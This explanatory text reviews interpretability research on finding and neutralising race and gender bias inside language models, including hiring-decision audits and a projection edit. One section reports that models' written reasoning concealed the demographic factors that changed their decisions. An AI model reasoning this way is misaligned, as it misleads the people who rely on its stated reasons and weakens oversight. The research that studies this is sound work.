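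The test has several weaknesses. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the dangerous cases but also 30% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly do the task even before any changes were made. The version released in February had not been trained to follow instructions. Chance may also explain most of the changes in its answers. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers with some randomness in word choice, and mention turning that randomness off only for methods they tried on another model. If a second run had flagged dangerous cases at random, at the same rate as the first, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections.

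About 27 concepts are active at a time, as one would expect from a model designed to use at most 32. Basu and colleagues also argue that the concepts contribute almost nothing because the other 99.92% of their values are close to zero, but the model's design would explain this. A more worrying result is that the values of the danger concepts hardly differed between the cases the model detected and those it missed.

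A post-hoc method did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Basu and colleagues calculated the difference between the model's internal states in detected and missed cases, then shifted its states in that direction. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. They recommend that regulators ask for evidence that people can use an interpretability tool to find and correct errors, instead of assuming that a transparent design makes this possible.

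## Finding and removing bias inside large models

Nobody can understand a whole language model, but people may still be able to find the part that represents race or gender and stop it from affecting decisions. Some researchers interpret a model's features and switch off the ones that are irrelevant to the decision. Others use labelled examples to calculate where the model represents a sensitive attribute, which doesn't require interpreting its features.

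### Removing gender from a classifier of occupations

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an early experiment with short biographies from the *Bias in Bios* (2019) data set. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the internal signals of a small language model. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every case right by detecting gender.

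Single neurons were almost impossible to interpret, probably because of superposition. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders to split the signals into features, and found 67 that mattered for the predictions. After looking at the texts that activated each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to a person's occupation and switched them off. The table shows the accuracy on test data with equal numbers of men and women in both occupations. The last row gives the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

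| | Original | 55 features off | Features off, then retrained | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Worst group | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |

In this case people did find the bias by reading, but the task was easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this easy test with fewer features and less computing time.

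Deleting words works less well on the full data set, which has 28 occupations. *Bias in Bios* deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr", but *Null It Out* (2020) still found a correlation of 0.71 between an occupation's share of women and its gap in true positive rates between men and women. The classifier was evidently picking up gender from other words.

### Bias in hiring decisions

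In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a more realistic task. They gave language models 111 real résumés of people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé came in four versions, with names and pronouns that suggested a black man, a black woman, a white man or a white woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about fairness.

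With a simple prompt, the models selected candidates from all groups for interviews at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's information, the interview rate for black candidates was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than for white candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 2 to 12 points higher in four open-weight models. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. The gaps favored the same groups with information from General Motors and Palantir, and they remained when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

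None of the four instructions reliably prevented this. The one that explicitly prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups left a racial gap of 4 points for Mistral Small, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three instructions. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash it left a gap of 11 points, about twice as large as with two of the others. Asking models to give a short reason before deciding made the gaps smaller, but they grew again when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

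Newer models look better in simple tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted white applicants 2.1 points more often than black ones and men 1.9 points more often than women. Later models either had no significant gap or favoured black applicants by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. However, the prompts included neither a description of company culture nor a strict limit on interviews, the details that exposed the bias in the earlier study.

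The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the difference came from words the researchers had added to each version, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. A model that prefers to interview women might still suggest paying them less, and an audit of interviews alone would not detect this.

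### Whether the written reasoning discloses the bias

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, so reading it would not have shown an employer that either had affected a decision. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it in the tests where the gaps were significant. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her long experience and leadership, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing his military background and lack of modern technology experience.

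*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for undisclosed biases. A language model suggests factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, the method creates pairs of applications that differ in it and tests whether the decisions change. The researchers count a factor as undisclosed if the tested model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. On the same résumés, they found undisclosed preferences for women in five of seven models and for candidates with black-sounding names in five. Most of these preferences were 3 to 5 points.

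Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But these mentions weren't always full disclosures. In loan decisions, Grok noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant, a claim a reader can't verify without comparing decisions.

### How to neutralise race and gender inside a model

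Since neither instructions nor reasoning solved the problem, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal signals. One can picture the list of numbers for a token at each layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers used artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, with labels for race and gender, and did the following for each attribute and layer:

1. Calculate the average point for each group, r₁ and r₀.
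2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation σ, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₀·u).
4. Whenever the model processes a token, move its point v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Unlike steering in Steerling-8B, which adds a concept, this edit holds the attribute at a neutral value.

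Suppose a layer had only two dimensions, both with a standard deviation of 1. The average point is (5, 5) for texts with white-sounding names and (2, 1) for texts with black-sounding names. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Along u, the averages are at 7 and 2, and the midpoint is 4.5.

Suppose the model represents a résumé as (6, 3) with a white-sounding name and as (3, −1) with a black-sounding one. The first point is at 6 along u, so the edit moves it back by 1.5. The second is at 1, so it moves forward by 3.5. Both end up at (5.1, 1.8), so the next layer receives the same input for both. The edit moves every point parallel to u onto the same line, which is perpendicular to u. A point's position along that line doesn't change, so the model keeps any information about the candidate's skills stored there but loses any stored along u.

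Setting the position along u to zero instead would also make the two points identical, at (2.4, −1.8), but zero is below both group averages, 2 and 7. The Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers when the researchers tried this.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that removes the linear connection between the points and an attribute, which makes the group averages equal. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a single direction is a special case of this edit if the data are standardised first. Points with equal group averages can still carry information about the attribute. For example, if one group's members lie at −1 or +1 on a line and the other's lie at 0, the averages are equal but the groups are still easy to tell apart. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49% after the edit,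 but a small neural network still classified 85% correctly.

### What the edit achieved

The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions and calculated from Karvonen and Marks' raw figures. Positive numbers mean higher interview rates for black candidates or women. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta prompt | Race, after edit | Gender, Meta prompt | Gender, after edit | MMLU points lost |
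|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The edit almost closed the racial gaps and reduced the larger gender gaps, mostly with little loss of general ability. The averages look better than some of the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit increased the gender gap under one instruction from 3.6 to 5.4 points in favour of women, and under another it left a gap of 3.2 points in favour of men. Some of this may be chance, since each rate comes from about 220 decisions.

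The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted for interviews. Mistral Small accepted 46% of black candidates and 34% of white candidates before the edit, and 33% of both after it. Gemma-3 12B went from accepting 59% of black candidates and 48% of white candidates to accepting 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but Gemma's new rate was higher than its original rate for either group, so the edit must also have made it more likely to accept candidates in general.

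The method also worked when the résumés contained no names. The researchers instead listed membership of an alumni network, either for a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or for one where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral Small favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points before the edit and the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 point afterwards. This suggests that the model had used the college as a sign of race, although colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige.

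The edit requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers tested it only on the open-weight models. In the comments on *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, their summary of the work, they concede that they did not compare the edit with fine-tuning, another way to change the model. They left out detailed job descriptions because most candidates would not have matched any specific job, but they agree that it would be good to extend the work to realistic descriptions.

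### Why blindness does not secure fair results

Even a perfect edit would only ensure that a candidate gets the same decision whatever race or gender the résumé suggests. Suppose a model rejects people with career breaks, and women have more of these breaks than equally capable men. The test finds no gap because the female and male versions of a résumé contain the same breaks. But the model still rejects capable women more often than equally capable men. As with small models, making the model ignore gender does not remove the proxies for it. The edit could weaken a proxy that the model associates with gender, but it could not weaken a rule against career breaks that doesn't depend on gender.

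The hiring data also don't show which candidates would have done the job well, so nobody can use them to test for equal opportunity, but the biographies record people's true occupations. In *Null It Out*, the researchers repeatedly trained linear classifiers to predict gender from the signals of the language model BERT and removed the directions these classifiers used. The typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The paper notes that this kind of blindness to gender generally differs from equal opportunity, although the two are correlated.

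The two aims can conflict. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and in both groups qualified people score 10 and unqualified people score 0. The group averages are then 8 and 4. An edit that makes the averages equal might lower every score in group A by 2 and raise every score in group B by 2. Qualified people would then score 8 in group A but 12 in group B. Because the groups have different shares of qualified people, their averages can be equal both overall and among equally qualified people only if qualified and unqualified people have the same average score. The score would then no longer rank qualified people higher on average.

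He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for linear scores whenever the attribute and the true label are associated. In four image models, they also found that standard erasure left the attribute detectable among cases with the same true label. Karvonen and Marks avoid the conflict by calculating their directions from matched texts, but this also means their edit doesn't equalise average scores among real applicants. More broadly, *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no data representation can guarantee equalized odds for every possible task.

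The edit is also limited to attributes that someone thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks covered only bias between black and white candidates and between men and women. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, and that others favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Their method can find biases that people overlook, but only if the language model suggests them. Some of these preferences may be legitimate, and the method can't determine which ones are.

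In the hiring study, the researchers found the bias and confirmed the repair by comparing interview rates. They also tried to predict the bias from the models' features. A model seemed to become more biased on realistic prompts when more features related to race or gender influenced its decision on a simple prompt. But they tested few models, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. Since a paragraph about company culture was enough to bring out the bias, an employer who uses the edit would have to measure interview rates again after changing the prompt.
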